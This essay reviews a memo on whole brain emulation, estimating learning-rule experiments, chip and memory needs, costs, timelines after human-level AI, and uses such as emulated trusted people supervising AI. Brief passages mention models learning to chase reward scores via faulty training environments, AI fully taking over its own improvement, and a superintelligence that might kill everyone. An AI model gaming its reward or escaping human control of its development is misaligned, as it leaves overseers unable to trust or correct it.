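The direct way to find the rules is to grow neurons, stimulate them in a known way, then preserve them and measure what changed. Each measurement would cost about $30 to $100. A million measurements would cost about $100 million, and 100 million would cost $5–10 billion, more than the memo's cheaper scan.

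Nobody knows how many measurements are necessary, because nobody has worked out the full learning rules for even one type of neuron. If there are 1,000 types, a million measurements allow 1,000 for each, enough to test every combination of ten input patterns, ten mixtures of surrounding chemicals and ten lengths of time once. If the neuron's past activity also matters and takes ten values, the total rises to ten million. Two more such factors raise it to a billion.

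Researchers could instead simulate the molecules. A 2025 simulation by Bartol and colleagues took about 2,400 hours of processor time to model ten seconds in a single dendritic spine, the tiny bump where a synapse sits, and it covered only one chain of reactions. The memo estimates that a useful simulated measurement would cost $20,000 to $2 million on graphics chips. Each would show the whole course of events, not just the end, so it might be worth 10 to 100 physical measurements. That is not enough to make up the difference in cost, though better algorithms could change this.

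Mistakes in the learning rules are also hard to notice because their effects can build up slowly. If a model's synapses strengthen by an extra 1% a day, they take 70 days to double in strength, whereas faulty ion channels make neurons fire at the wrong times, which is visible within a second. Real brains have ways of correcting such drift, which an emulation would also have to reproduce.

A more optimistic commenter on *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argued that large brains may tolerate crude models of neurons, because artificial neural networks still work after engineers delete connections or round off their numbers. Another commenter replied that random errors tend to cancel out, but an error that affects every neuron in the same way does not. For example, a microgram of LSD in the brain is only about ten molecules per synapse, yet it changes a person's whole experience. The first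 commenter answered that LSD also affects small groups of neurons in a dish, so researchers could detect an error that large in a simple test.

That is a good answer for errors that appear quickly, but a dish of neurons is much less likely to reveal an error that takes months to affect someone's character. The animal models described above don't resolve this either, because none of them learns from experience as the living animal does.

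Researchers may at least have to do most of this work only once. People differ much more in their wiring than in their learning rules, so researchers could reuse the rules and adjust them for each person's genes.

### Running the model

Zanichelli and colleagues' more realistic model of a human brain divides each neuron into five compartments and updates everything 10,000 times a second. It needs

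8.6 × 10¹⁰ neurons × 3.45 × 10⁶ + 1.7 × 10¹⁴ synapses × 8 × 10⁴ ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.

Synapses account for 98% of this, and more than 99.9% of their updates are wasted because no signal has arrived. Neurons in the cortex fire only one to five times a second on average. The memo suggests updating a synapse only when a signal arrives. At one signal per second, each synapse would then need about 100 operations per second instead of 80,000. The saving for the whole brain is smaller, perhaps a factor of 10 to 50, because the neurons still need constant updates and graphics chips handle scattered signals badly.

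The memo's central guess is that including learning would only double the computation, but nobody knows the learning rules that the computer would have to apply.

With these savings, processing speed is no longer the limit. The memo's estimate is that about 5,000 Nvidia H100 chips would be fast enough, but this counts the benefit of lower-precision arithmetic twice. The correct figure is about 9,000. Storing the model's synapses would take more chips than either figure.

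The memo says that an emulation has to keep three to five petabytes in memory and that 10,000 to 40,000 H100s would be enough, with 20,000 as the central estimate. But each H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so 20,000 of them hold only 1.6 petabytes. Storing three to five petabytes would take 37,500 to 62,500 H100s.

The memo's appendix explains the difference. Its central case deletes many of the weakest synapses to reduce the model to about two petabytes, and the 10,000-chip case deletes even more. Only the 40,000-chip case keeps them all, at 3.5 petabytes. The main text mentions deletion as a way to reduce the number of chips further, although the central figure already includes it.

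Nobody has tested this on a realistic model of a brain. It seems especially risky in an emulation that is supposed to learn, since a synapse that is weak now might have grown stronger later. For an emulation that keeps all its synapses, around 44,000 H100s is a better estimate than 20,000. Newer chips with more memory would reduce that number. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra has 288 gigabytes, so 10,400 to 17,400 of them could hold three to five petabytes.

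According to the memo, such an emulation would run at up to five times human speed. Actual simulations are much slower. The largest had 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 graphics chips and ran about 120 times slower than real time. Bradley and Saad mention a model of the human cerebellum with 68 billion neurons that ran about 600 times slower than real time. Both were tests of whether computers could handle a network of that size. Their builders had no human connectome, so they filled in the individual connections from statistics and coarse anatomical data.

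## 2012 to 2026: AI built from scratch overtakes emulation

Hanson's case for emulation assumed that computers would match the brain's power long before anyone could write a mind to run on them. But nobody had to write one, because training turns computation and data into software that people wouldn't otherwise know how to code, as Carlsmith (2020) points out in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*. Between 2012 and 2026, training worked far better than most people in the earlier dispute had expected.

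### From photographs to agents

In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto trained an artificial neural network on 1.2 million labelled photographs. Given five guesses per picture, it named the right object about 85% of the time, while the next best team in that year's competition managed 74%. Networks of this kind dated from the 1980s, but researchers now had far more labelled pictures, and graphics cards fast enough to train a network on them.

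Developers then applied much the same method to other problems. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing about five million games against itself. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, learned to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. It could then translate, answer questions and write simple programs without separate training for any of these tasks.

By January 2025, some people thought this first stage of training, known as pretraining, was nearing its limits. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, described growing evidence of this, and a shift towards models that reason at length before answering. Companies taught models to do this mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model works on practice problems and training strengthens whatever earns a high score.

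Company figures from December 2026 show that reinforcement learning made a big difference. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published the pretraining loss of Anthropic's models, which measures how badly they predict text. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning models o1 and o3 all had a loss of about 0.90, but they scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on an index that Anthropic compiles from many tests of ability, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). GPT-4.5 predicted text clearly better than o3 but scored only 137. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on a similar index rose almost twice as fast from April 2024 as before, at about the time reasoning models appeared.

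Pretraining then started improving again. The loss of Anthropic's Claude models stayed at 0.279 from June 2024 to February 2025, but fell to 0.250 by April 2026 and to 0.237 in Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model. Fable 5.2 scores 179.4 on Anthropic's index, and an unreleased model from November 2026 scores 186.3. Comparisons between companies are rough, because each measures loss on different text and Anthropic tested its own models at their best settings.

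Better methods account for much of this progress. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using each year's public data and designs from 2019 to 2025. The newer data reduced the computation needed for the same performance by a factor of 12, and the newer designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold. Their largest experiments used 10¹⁹ operations, far fewer than a commercial model uses, so the split between data and designs may be different for commercial models. *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60% or 80% of overall AI progress to better algorithms.

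### What AI can do in December 2026

The leading models now work as agents, carrying out long tasks with software tools and little or no help. They also do original mathematics. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how, on October 16, an internal Claude model with no human input found the core of a fast algorithm for 3-SAT, a standard problem in logic. The algorithm refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which much of theoretical computer science had relied on. OpenAI published its own refutation with a machine-checked proof.

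AI also does a growing share of the work of building AI. OpenAI (2026), in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, estimates that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic's engineers merge into its codebase, according to Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence*.

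AI can write most of the code and still speed up research only slightly, because research also needs experiments, computing power and ideas. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI makes engineering about 1.6 times as fast but overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. Outsiders find the speed-up hard to check. Staff at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had extensive access to Anthropic for their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative.

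DeepMind co-founders Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg both think human-level AI is close, but they set different thresholds for it. According to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026), Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years, by which he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has proposed testing whether a model trained only on what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity. Legg uses a lower threshold, which he calls "Minimal AGI", and provisionally gives it a 65% chance of being reached before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026).

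Both men helped found a company that builds AI, so they have reasons to be optimistic. But even if each man's prediction is ten years too early, human-level AI would arrive before the late 2040s, Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation.

### How much came from neuroscience?

People who favour studying the brain can claim some of the credit. Zador, Fellous and colleagues argue in *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) that the major leaps in AI all began in neuroscience. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts modelled the neuron as a logical gate, and Frank Rosenblatt turned that model into a machine that could learn. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found that the visual cortex processes images in a hierarchy. Kunihiko Fukushima and later Yann LeCun used that hierarchy as the basis for convolutional networks, the type that won the 2012 competition.

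Zador and colleagues' more recent examples are weaker. They trace attention, the central mechanism in today's language models, to the way the cortex devotes its resources to relevant inputs. But engineers introduced it in 2014 to help translation programs look back at the relevant words of a sentence, and they could easily have thought of it without neuroscience. Ideas have also passed from AI to neuroscience. Richard Sutton published a method of learning from errors in predicted reward in 1988, and neuroscientists reported in 1997 that dopamine neurons seem to signal the same kind of error.

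Even the convolutional network differs importantly from the brain, because it applies the same connection strengths at every position in an image, whereas each synapse in the cortex has its own strength and no obvious way to copy its neighbour's. Most later improvements, such as better optimisation methods and cleaner data, owe little to biology. Neuroscience therefore seems to have contributed a great deal to AI's foundations but little to its progress since 2012.

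Whatever AI did borrow was small. An artificial neuron follows a rule that fits on one line,

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b),

where the x's are its inputs, the w's are the strengths of its connections, b is a constant and f is a simple function. Training sets the strengths from data. By contrast, copying a particular human brain means measuring about 170 trillion synapses. Nobody needed a connectome for any of the borrowed ideas, and most of them are older than the first complete connectome of any animal, the worm's in 1986.

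This record supports Tyler's prediction that engineers would borrow ideas from the brain without scanning one. It makes Hanson's 1994 argument much less relevant but doesn't refute it, since Hanson was considering what would happen if AI proved very hard to design.

Both men also framed the choice as copying a mind or designing one. Language models fit neither description, because developers train them instead of designing their inner workings. Emulation's special advantage had seemed to be that it could produce intelligence without a theory of it. Machine learning offered the same advantage without requiring anyone to slice up a brain.

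### Training a model and running a brain

The two routes can be compared by counting arithmetic operations. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). An emulated human brain that can learn would need about 3 × 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s to run in real time if its programmers skip the synapses that are doing nothing. The same 10²⁶ operations would therefore run one emulated brain for

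10²⁶ ÷ (3 × 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸) ≈ 10⁸ to 3.3 × 10⁸ seconds,

or about 3 to 11 years. The table adds two earlier models, with approximate figures. Its last column uses Carlsmith's estimate that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is probably enough to match what the brain can do.

| Training run | Operations | Time for one emulated brain | Time at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2012 image network | 5 × 10¹⁷ | 0.5 to 1.7 seconds | 8 minutes |
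| GPT-3 (2020) | 3.1 × 10²³ | 4 to 12 days | 10 years |
| Ceiling for most 2026 Claude models | 10²⁶ | 3 to 11 years | 3,200 years |

So the computation behind the breakthrough of 2012 would have run an emulated brain for about a second.

According to the discussion under backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, the 10²⁶ figure includes reinforcement learning, and many models used considerably less. But the figure is only for "most" Claude models, and one reader suspects that the strongest ones, Mythos and Fable, took more. It also covers only a single training run, leaving out the large amount of computation that developers use for experiments, failed attempts and artificial training data. The emulation figure similarly leaves out the work of scanning a brain and discovering the neuron rules.

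Training a model also takes a large amount of computing only once, while an emulation would need it for as long as it ran. After training a model, a company can run many copies on a few chips each, but every extra emulation would need its own warehouse of chips.

Hardware makes emulation look even worse, because graphics chips suit AI training far better than they suit simulated neurons. At 40% of their top speed, about 8,000 H100 chips could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in a year. An emulation that keeps all its synapses needs around 44,000 of these chips just to fit in memory. The same 8,000 chip-years would therefore run it for only about two months, or perhaps eleven months of subjective time at five times human speed.

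### What Carlsmith estimated

Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and tried four ways of estimating the computation needed to match the brain. He put most weight on counting the signals between cells. The brain has about 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and he thinks a typical neuron fires between 0.1 and 1 times per second, which makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals through synapses every second. Allowing 1 to 100 operations for each signal gives

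(10¹³ to 10¹⁵) × (1 to 100) = 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

Computing when each of the 10¹¹ neurons fires adds a similar amount, at 100 to a million operations per second per neuron. Carlsmith's best guess is that learning and other kinds of signalling don't raise the total much, because most of these processes are slower, less precise or less common than ordinary signals.

Carlsmith also scaled up from the retina, whose function researchers understand fairly well. Detecting edges and motion as the retina does takes about 10⁹ calculations per second, which implies 10¹² to 10¹⁵ for the whole brain. The retina also does more than that, and artificial networks that predict its output more accurately imply 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰. He concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would more likely than not be enough, and that the chance of needing more than 10²¹ is less than 10%.

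Carlsmith estimated how much computation would be enough to do the brain's tasks by any method, not how much an emulation would need. He compares this to asking how many bricks would make a bridge as good as an existing steel one. Emulation is more like copying the steel bridge. It would use 300 to 1,000 times as much computation as his central figure, and the difference is roughly the extra computation needed to reproduce how the brain works and not only what it can do.

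His estimate also shows that hardware stopped being the obstacle some time ago. In 2020 the Fugaku supercomputer, which cost about $1 billion, was already 400 times as fast as his central figure. A single H100 now roughly matches that figure in raw speed, though it has far too little memory to store a description of a brain.

Brains may still learn far more efficiently than AI. At Carlsmith's figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a person has used about 10²⁴ operations by the age of thirty, a hundredth of the ceiling for a 2026 Claude model. But the gap could also exist because evolution did much of the brain's training in advance, or because Claude learned a hundred times as much. In any case, an emulation wouldn't be as efficient as the brain, because simulating a brain takes much more computation per second than Carlsmith's figure.

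### What remains of the case for emulation as a route

The best remaining argument for emulation is that it doesn't depend on machine learning continuing to improve. Zador and colleagues name three weaknesses of current AI that they think larger models are unlikely to fix. AI handles the physical world badly, and they write that as of October 2026 no system could walk into an unfamiliar kitchen and make an omelette. Most models stop learning once their training ends. Models also use enormous amounts of energy and data.

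An emulation of a scanned adult would already know how to crack an egg, so it wouldn't have to learn such things from internet text. In reinforcement learning, a carelessly designed reward can teach a model to chase high scores instead of doing the job. Anthropic runs thousands of practice environments, and 机器之心 reports that faulty ones may have contributed to some recent misbehaviour. An emulation would avoid this problem because it would already have human motives, so nobody would have to design a reward for it.

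Emulation would solve fewer of the listed problems than it first appears to. An emulation would keep learning only if its builders knew the brain's learning rules, which nobody does. It would also make the energy problem worse, because the brain's low power consumption comes from its tissue, which a software copy lacks. A brain runs on about 20 watts, while an emulation running on 44,000 H100s would draw about 31 megawatts, or 1.5 million times as much. In a little over two months, it would use the 50 gigawatt-hours that Zador and colleagues give for training a leading language model.

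Another attraction of emulation is that anyone can check its milestones. Researchers can test whether a model of a fly's brain predicts which neurons fire, then move on to the mouse, the monkey and the human. AI developers have found their own progress increasingly difficult to measure, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report the same difficulty with the abilities relevant to AI research.

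Zador and colleagues offer a timetable of this kind. They consider a coarse model of the mouse brain feasible within five years, and they place a model based on a primate connectome at ten years and a working model of the human brain at twenty. They admit that five-year projections tend to be optimistic. More importantly, these models would be "digital twins", which can leave out much detail and needn't copy any individual. Success at the early steps also wouldn't guarantee success at the later ones, because a team could pass every test of short-term activity in flies and mice and still not know how to make a human emulation remember the previous day.

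### What would have to stall

For emulation to become the route to human-level AI, AI built from scratch would have to stop short of that level for a long time. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that forecasts from prediction markets and models based on computing trends centre on the 2030s, while some heads of AI laboratories expected AGI within one to four years. If those laboratory heads are right, emulation would arrive about twenty years after AGI, even on Schons's optimistic date.

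Only one of the forecasts they review suggests that AI and emulation might arrive at about the same time. In a large survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, about when Schons thinks a human emulation might succeed. But the researchers answered in 2023, before reasoning models and today's agents, and the median was already 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey.

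The cause of the stall matters too. If machine learning researchers ran out of ideas, brain research could carry on. If chips became scarce or investors lost their money, emulation would slow too, since it needs tens of thousands of the same chips and relies on machine learning to trace neurons. In either case people would still have the AI of 2026, so an emulation would have to do something those systems can't.

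The other possibility is a political halt, and slowing down has become a respectable idea. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that companies agree on limits to pretraining loss and not cross them until they can better understand and monitor their models. Anthropic said it would postpone its next large pretraining run by at least six weeks. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a proposed speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. These are plans to make AI development safer as it continues, and a six-week delay is far shorter than the decades that emulation would need.

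A much longer halt would be hard to enforce because one full emulation needs roughly as many chips as training a leading AI model. About 44,000 H100s, running at 40% of top speed, can complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in a little over two months. A government that wanted emulation to come first would have to let emulation projects own that much computing power while preventing them from using it to train such a model.

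## 2026: emulation after human-level AI, its delay, price and uses

If AI built from scratch reaches human level first, people could use it to build an emulation. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* expects this to take at least about a year and doubts that emulations would be worth much once they arrived. Its author says Claude wrote most of the appendices behind the estimates, and some of the arithmetic needs correcting.

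### How long the work would take

The memo assumes that a superintelligence directs the work, so tracing neurons costs almost nothing and nobody wastes an experiment. Three steps would still have to happen mostly one after another.

| Step | Duration | What a superintelligence could shorten | What it probably couldn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derive the neuron rules | 3–12 months | The number of experiments | The 1–3 months that neurons take to mature in a dish |
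| Test the method on a mouse | 2–4 months | Tracing, and finding the cause of a mismatch | Treating and imaging the tissue |
| Scan a human brain | 2–4 months | Tracing, and building the microscopes | The chemical treatment of each block |

The durations add up to 7 to 20 months. According to the memo, six months is very optimistic and more than a year is realistic. These estimates start from when a superintelligence is available, so if human-level AI took two years to become superintelligent, emulation would arrive about three years after human-level AI.

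The time it takes to grow neurons is the firmest limit. Researchers need at least one batch of cells to derive the rules and another to check them. Simulating the molecules in a synapse might avoid the wait, and a superintelligence could need fewer simulations and use less computation for each. But simulations can be slow too. The 2025 simulation of one synapse took about ten days on a single machine to cover ten seconds. At that speed, simulating an hour of learning would take about ten years, and extra machines might not help much because each moment depends on the one before. Simulations would have to run 40 times faster to finish within the three months that a batch of cells can take. A superintelligence might well achieve that, since it may not need to track every molecule separately.

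The mouse test's schedule is more flexible. While waiting for the neuron rules, researchers could record how living mice learn. They could then run the emulated mouse faster than real time to catch mistakes that would take months to appear at normal speed.

The time needed to scan a human brain depends mostly on equipment. A one-year scan would need about 16,000 microscopes, so a scan lasting two to four months would need 48,000 to 96,000. Twenty rounds of staining would raise that range to between one and two million. Manufacturers currently make a few hundred comparable instruments a year. The chemistry may be less of an obstacle. The memo gives a minimum of several weeks for it, but the treatments listed for one block of tissue total about 34 hours.

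Spending more money could also save time. The memo proposes scanning a human brain only after the mouse test succeeds, because scanning destroys the brain and any molecule missed the first time can't be measured later. A project with several donated brains could scan one before the mouse test succeeds and risk wasting it. That might save up to four months, at a cost of a few billion dollars for each failure.

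### Could a superintelligence find a better way to scan?

The memo doubts that a living brain could be scanned for emulation without damage. Current methods for scanning living brains are far too coarse or reach only about a millimetre deep, and the memo suggests that no physical channel could carry petabytes out of a living brain without harming it. It also says that this view does not reflect much thought about alternatives such as nanoscale robots.

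The amount of data is a weak reason for doubt. A brain's wiring takes about 1.7 × 10¹⁶ bits to describe, so reading it out over a year requires

1.7 × 10¹⁶ bits ÷ 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 540 million bits per second,

which a good home internet connection can carry. Each neuron accounts for only about 200,000 bits, or 25 kilobytes. The zettabyte of images in current plans arises because microscopes photograph everything and leave computers to find the synapses afterwards. Devices inside the brain could send only the results. The hard part would be building a device that can examine some 2,000 synapses without disturbing them, and nobody knows how to do that.

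Better methods for dead tissue are easier to imagine. X-rays can image thicker pieces than electron microscopes can, so the tissue needs less slicing. According to the memo, one X-ray method would take millions of years to scan a human brain. But a researcher who wants to combine X-rays from a particle accelerator with expanded tissue has worked out what a one-year scan would require. The plan is to expand the tissue 11-fold and scan it with voxels 27 nanometres wide. That would take about a twentieth as many voxels as a 10-nanometre scan.

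Even an instant scanner would save only 2 to 4 of the 7 to 20 months, so the memo's estimate of the delay doesn't depend much on whether its assumptions about scanning are right. A scanner that left the brain unharmed would matter more for finding volunteers.

*How to upload a mind in three not so easy steps* predicts that each emulation after the first will be easier. The memo reaches broadly the same conclusion, because later projects could reuse the neuron rules.

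### What an hour of emulation would cost

The memo's central case uses 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips at $2 an hour each, or $40,000 an hour in total. If the emulation runs at one to five times human speed, an hour of its own time costs $8,000 to $40,000. A senior worker costs about $200 an hour, so the emulation is 40 to 200 times as expensive.

Five times human speed looks too fast. For every signal that reaches a synapse, the computer must fetch and update about 64 bytes. If each synapse receives one signal per second, 170 trillion synapses need about 11 petabytes of memory traffic per second. An H100 can move about 3 terabytes per second, but only 10–30% of that when the data are scattered, by the memo's estimate. So 20,000 chips can move 6 to 18 petabytes per second, which is enough for one to three times human speed if the builders have already deleted the weakest synapses to make the model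 fit. The table includes this correction.

| Version | H100s | Cost per hour | Speed | Cost compared with a senior worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The memo's central case | 20,000 | $40,000 | 1 to 5 times human | 40 to 200 times |
| The same, limited by memory traffic | 20,000 | $40,000 | 1 to 3 times human | 70 to 200 times |
| All synapses kept, limited by memory traffic | 44,000 | $88,000 | 1.2 to 3.6 times human | 120 to 370 times |

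Emulations look even more expensive when compared with AI. A language model can write a 2,000-word document for a few cents. An emulation would take several hours to write one, at about a million times the price. The documents may differ in quality, but the price gap is large enough to allow for a big difference. The 20,000 chips could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model at once.

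Cheaper computing would eventually make emulations affordable. If prices fell at the rates Sandberg and Bostrom gave in 2008, an emulation that cost 200 times as much as a human worker would cost the same as one in about 9 to 15 years. The relevant price is now the price of fast memory, which may fall at a different rate. AI would also get cheaper, so emulations could come to cost less than people and still cost far more than AI.

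### Distilling an emulation into a smaller network

Distillation means training a smaller network to imitate a larger one. If distillation could compress an emulation to Carlsmith's central figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a few chips might run it for less than a human worker's wage.

How well this would work depends on the smaller network's training data. If the brain divides neatly into regions, developers could train a substitute for each region on the emulation's neural signals, of which there are perhaps 10¹¹ per second. If they can use only the emulation's behaviour, they get a few words or movements per second.

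The memo's guess is that developers could distil the next few seconds of someone's behaviour fairly cheaply. It treats distilling how a person's beliefs and memories change over months as much less certain, because the training data might have to include months or years of the emulation's life. Each year costs $350 million at human speed. Putting an emulated person through years of experience to produce data may also be morally wrong.

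*Alignment as uploading with more steps* proposes training an AI to imitate one particular person without emulating their brain. According to the proposal, the main difficulty is that the model must learn the person without also having to predict the world around them, which requires a very carefully controlled training environment. The method resembles distillation from behaviour, but there is no emulation to produce more data on demand.

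### Copies of trusted people

The most common proposal is to copy people whom everyone trusts and have them supervise AI. *Digital people could make AI safer* expected such copies to be much cheaper to consult than biological humans. At current prices they would be far more expensive, and they would also be scarce. All of the world's 40 million H100 equivalents could run about 2,000 emulations, and 1% of those chips could run about 20. A thousand copies of one good engineer would need between half and slightly more than all of the world's AI chips.

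Governments could afford a small team of emulations if the work mattered enough, since twenty would cost about $7 billion a year. But they would need a reason not to hire twenty humans instead, and according to the memo, there is little reason to trust emulations more than humans. Small errors in the neuron rules might produce someone who is effectively drunk or insane, and even a perfect copy might not stay trustworthy in such strange circumstances. People can also inspect the inner workings of AI models much better than those of emulations, according to the memo, and will have put far more effort into testing them.

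The claim about visibility is doubtful. An emulation's builders could inspect every neuron and synapse, just as developers can inspect every number inside a language model. In the discussion of *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, one supporter of emulation pointed out that nobody has a theory of how AI models think, despite having such access to them. Developers have more practice with AI, but that advantage might shrink.

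Another commenter there suggested organising many short-lived copies. Each would start from the same saved state, work for a fixed time and pass on its results. A person could trust the copies to judge one another's work, which nobody can yet trust AIs to do. The commenter gave more than a 20% chance that some workable arrangement of copies lasting six months could save the world within five years. The essay's reply was that a copy lasting 30 seconds couldn't tell good work from bad, but that five to ten hours might be enough and a month probably would be.

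Saving a copy after its briefing, and starting each run from that saved state, would reduce the cost. If a copy needs eight hours to understand a problem and two hours to work on it, each run costs $400,000 from the beginning but $80,000 from the saved state. But the copy has to remember the briefing, so even this short-lived version needs at least some of the rules for learning.

### Enhancing an emulation

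A more ambitious plan is to improve an emulation step by step until it becomes a superintelligence with human values. The memo gives two objections. Everyone would have to stop improving AI built from scratch while the slower method caught up, and making someone far more intelligent could change their personality beyond recognition.

Even *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that if a faithful human emulation existed, the second risk would be worth taking, with many safeguards, because unaligned AI is likely to be so dangerous.

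*3. Uploading* points out that emulations aren't aligned with humanity or with each other, because humans aren't aligned with other humans. This problem would remain even if enhancement worked perfectly. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* argues that a powerful model of its author would satisfy the author's values far better than an alien AI would. That is a good reason for the author to support the plan, but other people would need a different reason to trust the outcome.

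### Human values and long reflection

Researchers could study an emulation to learn what humans value, instead of putting it in charge. One emulation might be enough, so the price matters less. The memo argues that language models already encode a rich picture of human values, that researchers can interview people without killing them, and that an emulation would come too late to influence the first decisions about superintelligence. If people's values vary a lot, researchers would also have to scan many people.

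These are good reasons not to wait for emulation, but it would allow one experiment that interviews can't replace. Researchers could start the same emulated person twice from the same state, present the same moral arguments to each copy in a different order, and see whether both reach the same conclusion. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* suggests that even one person's values probably don't always converge, and that where they end up may depend on the person's surroundings. If so, an emulation would reveal a range of values that the person might come to hold, and somebody would still have to choose among them.

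The long reflection is a proposed period in which humanity takes its time to decide what to do with the future. Emulations could do some of this thinking at high speed. According to the memo, this is the hardest behaviour to emulate, speed up and check, because the emulation would have to stay faithful for a very long time. At three times human speed, a century of reflection would take 33 years and cost about $12 billion per person at today's prices.

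A 33-year delay is far too long during a race to build superintelligence, but might be acceptable after the race has ended safely. The memo's negative assessment of the proposed uses doesn't cover that later period, and the memo doesn't discuss predicting alien civilisations.

### Survival of individuals

Some people want emulation in order to go on living. A commenter on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* is interested in it mainly as a way to revive people whose brains were preserved after death, and expects this to happen mostly after the most dangerous changes in AI are over, if humanity survives them.

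Most of the memo's objections don't apply to this use. A cheaper AI can't replace emulation for a person who wants to be alive, and a preserved brain can wait decades for better technology. Revival mainly requires that civilisation survives and still cares about the people it preserved. *Planning for preservation in the age of AI* warns that a superintelligence might kill everyone, and that even if it liked humans, the future could go badly in many other ways.

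Living people may also have a reason to want emulation. In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) argues that people who want to match the speed and capacity of machines will probably have to leave their biological brains behind, either all at once through a scan or by replacing parts over time.

The price would have to fall from $350 million a year to $35,000, a drop of four tenfold reductions that would take about 15 to 26 years on the 2008 trends. Cheap emulation would also bring dangers. A commenter on *Digital people could make AI safer* wanted to slow the research because sadists could run many copies of a mind in extreme suffering. The reply was that the post concerned only whether emulation should come before human-level AI, and that such a threat would make people police computers more carefully.

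### If the world stops AI development

According to the memo, emulation could affect the arrival of superintelligence only if a global moratorium held back further AI development. *Paths and waystations in AI safety* lists global pauses and enhanced human labour, which could include emulations, among the milestones that might help make AI safe. A plan combining the two would use the pause to build emulations, which would then work on safety.

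Funding emulation now would help this plan only if it made the difference between finishing before the moratorium collapses and finishing after. Suppose the moratorium has a constant chance h of collapsing each month, emulation takes T months to build, and early funding saves Δ months. The chance that the saved months make the difference is about

V = e^(−hT) × (1 − e^(−hΔ)) ≈ hΔ × e^(−hT).

If h is tiny, the moratorium will probably last long enough anyway. If h is large, it will probably collapse long before anyone finishes. V is largest when h = 1/T, which means that the moratorium's expected life equals the time needed to build an emulation:

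V = Δ/(eT), where e ≈ 2.718.

With 0.3 months saved and 12 months to build, this comes to 0.3/(2.718 × 12), or about 0.9%. A moratorium with an expected life of either three months or ten years gives only about 0.2%. The memo's final estimate is 0.3%.

The 12-month figure is hard to reconcile with the moratorium because it assumes help from a superintelligence, which the moratorium would presumably prevent people from building. Without that help, emulation might take ten years, but early funding would also save more time because no superintelligence would make the earlier work obsolete. If $100 million saved six months out of 120, the maximum V would be about 1.8%, twice the memo's maximum. If it still saved only 0.3 months, the maximum would be 0.09%.

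A moratorium might also have to cover emulation research. One commenter on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argued that funding emulation would be the safest option once governments had banned AI research. The essay's reply was that emulation research is itself research into human-level AI and would help undermine the ban.

### What $100 million would buy

The memo estimates that all the emulation research done before human-level AI would save only half a month to three months afterwards, because AI would redo most of it. An extra $100 million would be between 3% and 50% of the field's spending, depending on how long human-level AI takes, which gives a saving of 0.1 to 0.3 months. The memo then multiplies four numbers: a 10% chance that emulations would be useful in principle, a 10% chance of a moratorium if they are, a reduction in existential risk of ten percentage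 points if they arrive in time, and the 0.3%:

10% × 10% × 10 percentage points × 0.3% = 0.0003 percentage points.

The memo concludes that $100 million would probably not be well spent, but $10 million might be. In its estimates, the smaller grant is five times better value because a tenth of the money is assumed to save half as much time. The method used for the $100 million estimate would give a saving of 0.01 to 0.05 months for $10 million, rather than 0.15, which would make the smaller grant less than twice as good value.

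The two 10% figures are guesses, and the result is proportional to both. Raising each to 30% makes the grant nine times as valuable, while lowering each to 3% makes it about one-eleventh as valuable. Emulations are also more likely to be useful under a moratorium than in general, because much of the memo's case against them is that AI would do the same work better and more cheaply, and under a moratorium people would have only the AI that existed when it began. The 10% estimate that emulations would be useful may therefore be too low, though it could still be right if the moratorium started late, when AI was already very capable.

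The grant might also bring human-level AI closer, which would reduce the time available for safety work. The memo estimates that neuroscience contributes about 3% of AI progress and that $100 million is about 7% of a year's spending on the relevant neuroscience. If human-level AI is N years away, the acceleration is

3% × N × 7%/N = 0.0021 years,

or about 0.8 days, whatever N is. The memo's range is 0.2 to 4 days, and it calls the effect essentially negligible.

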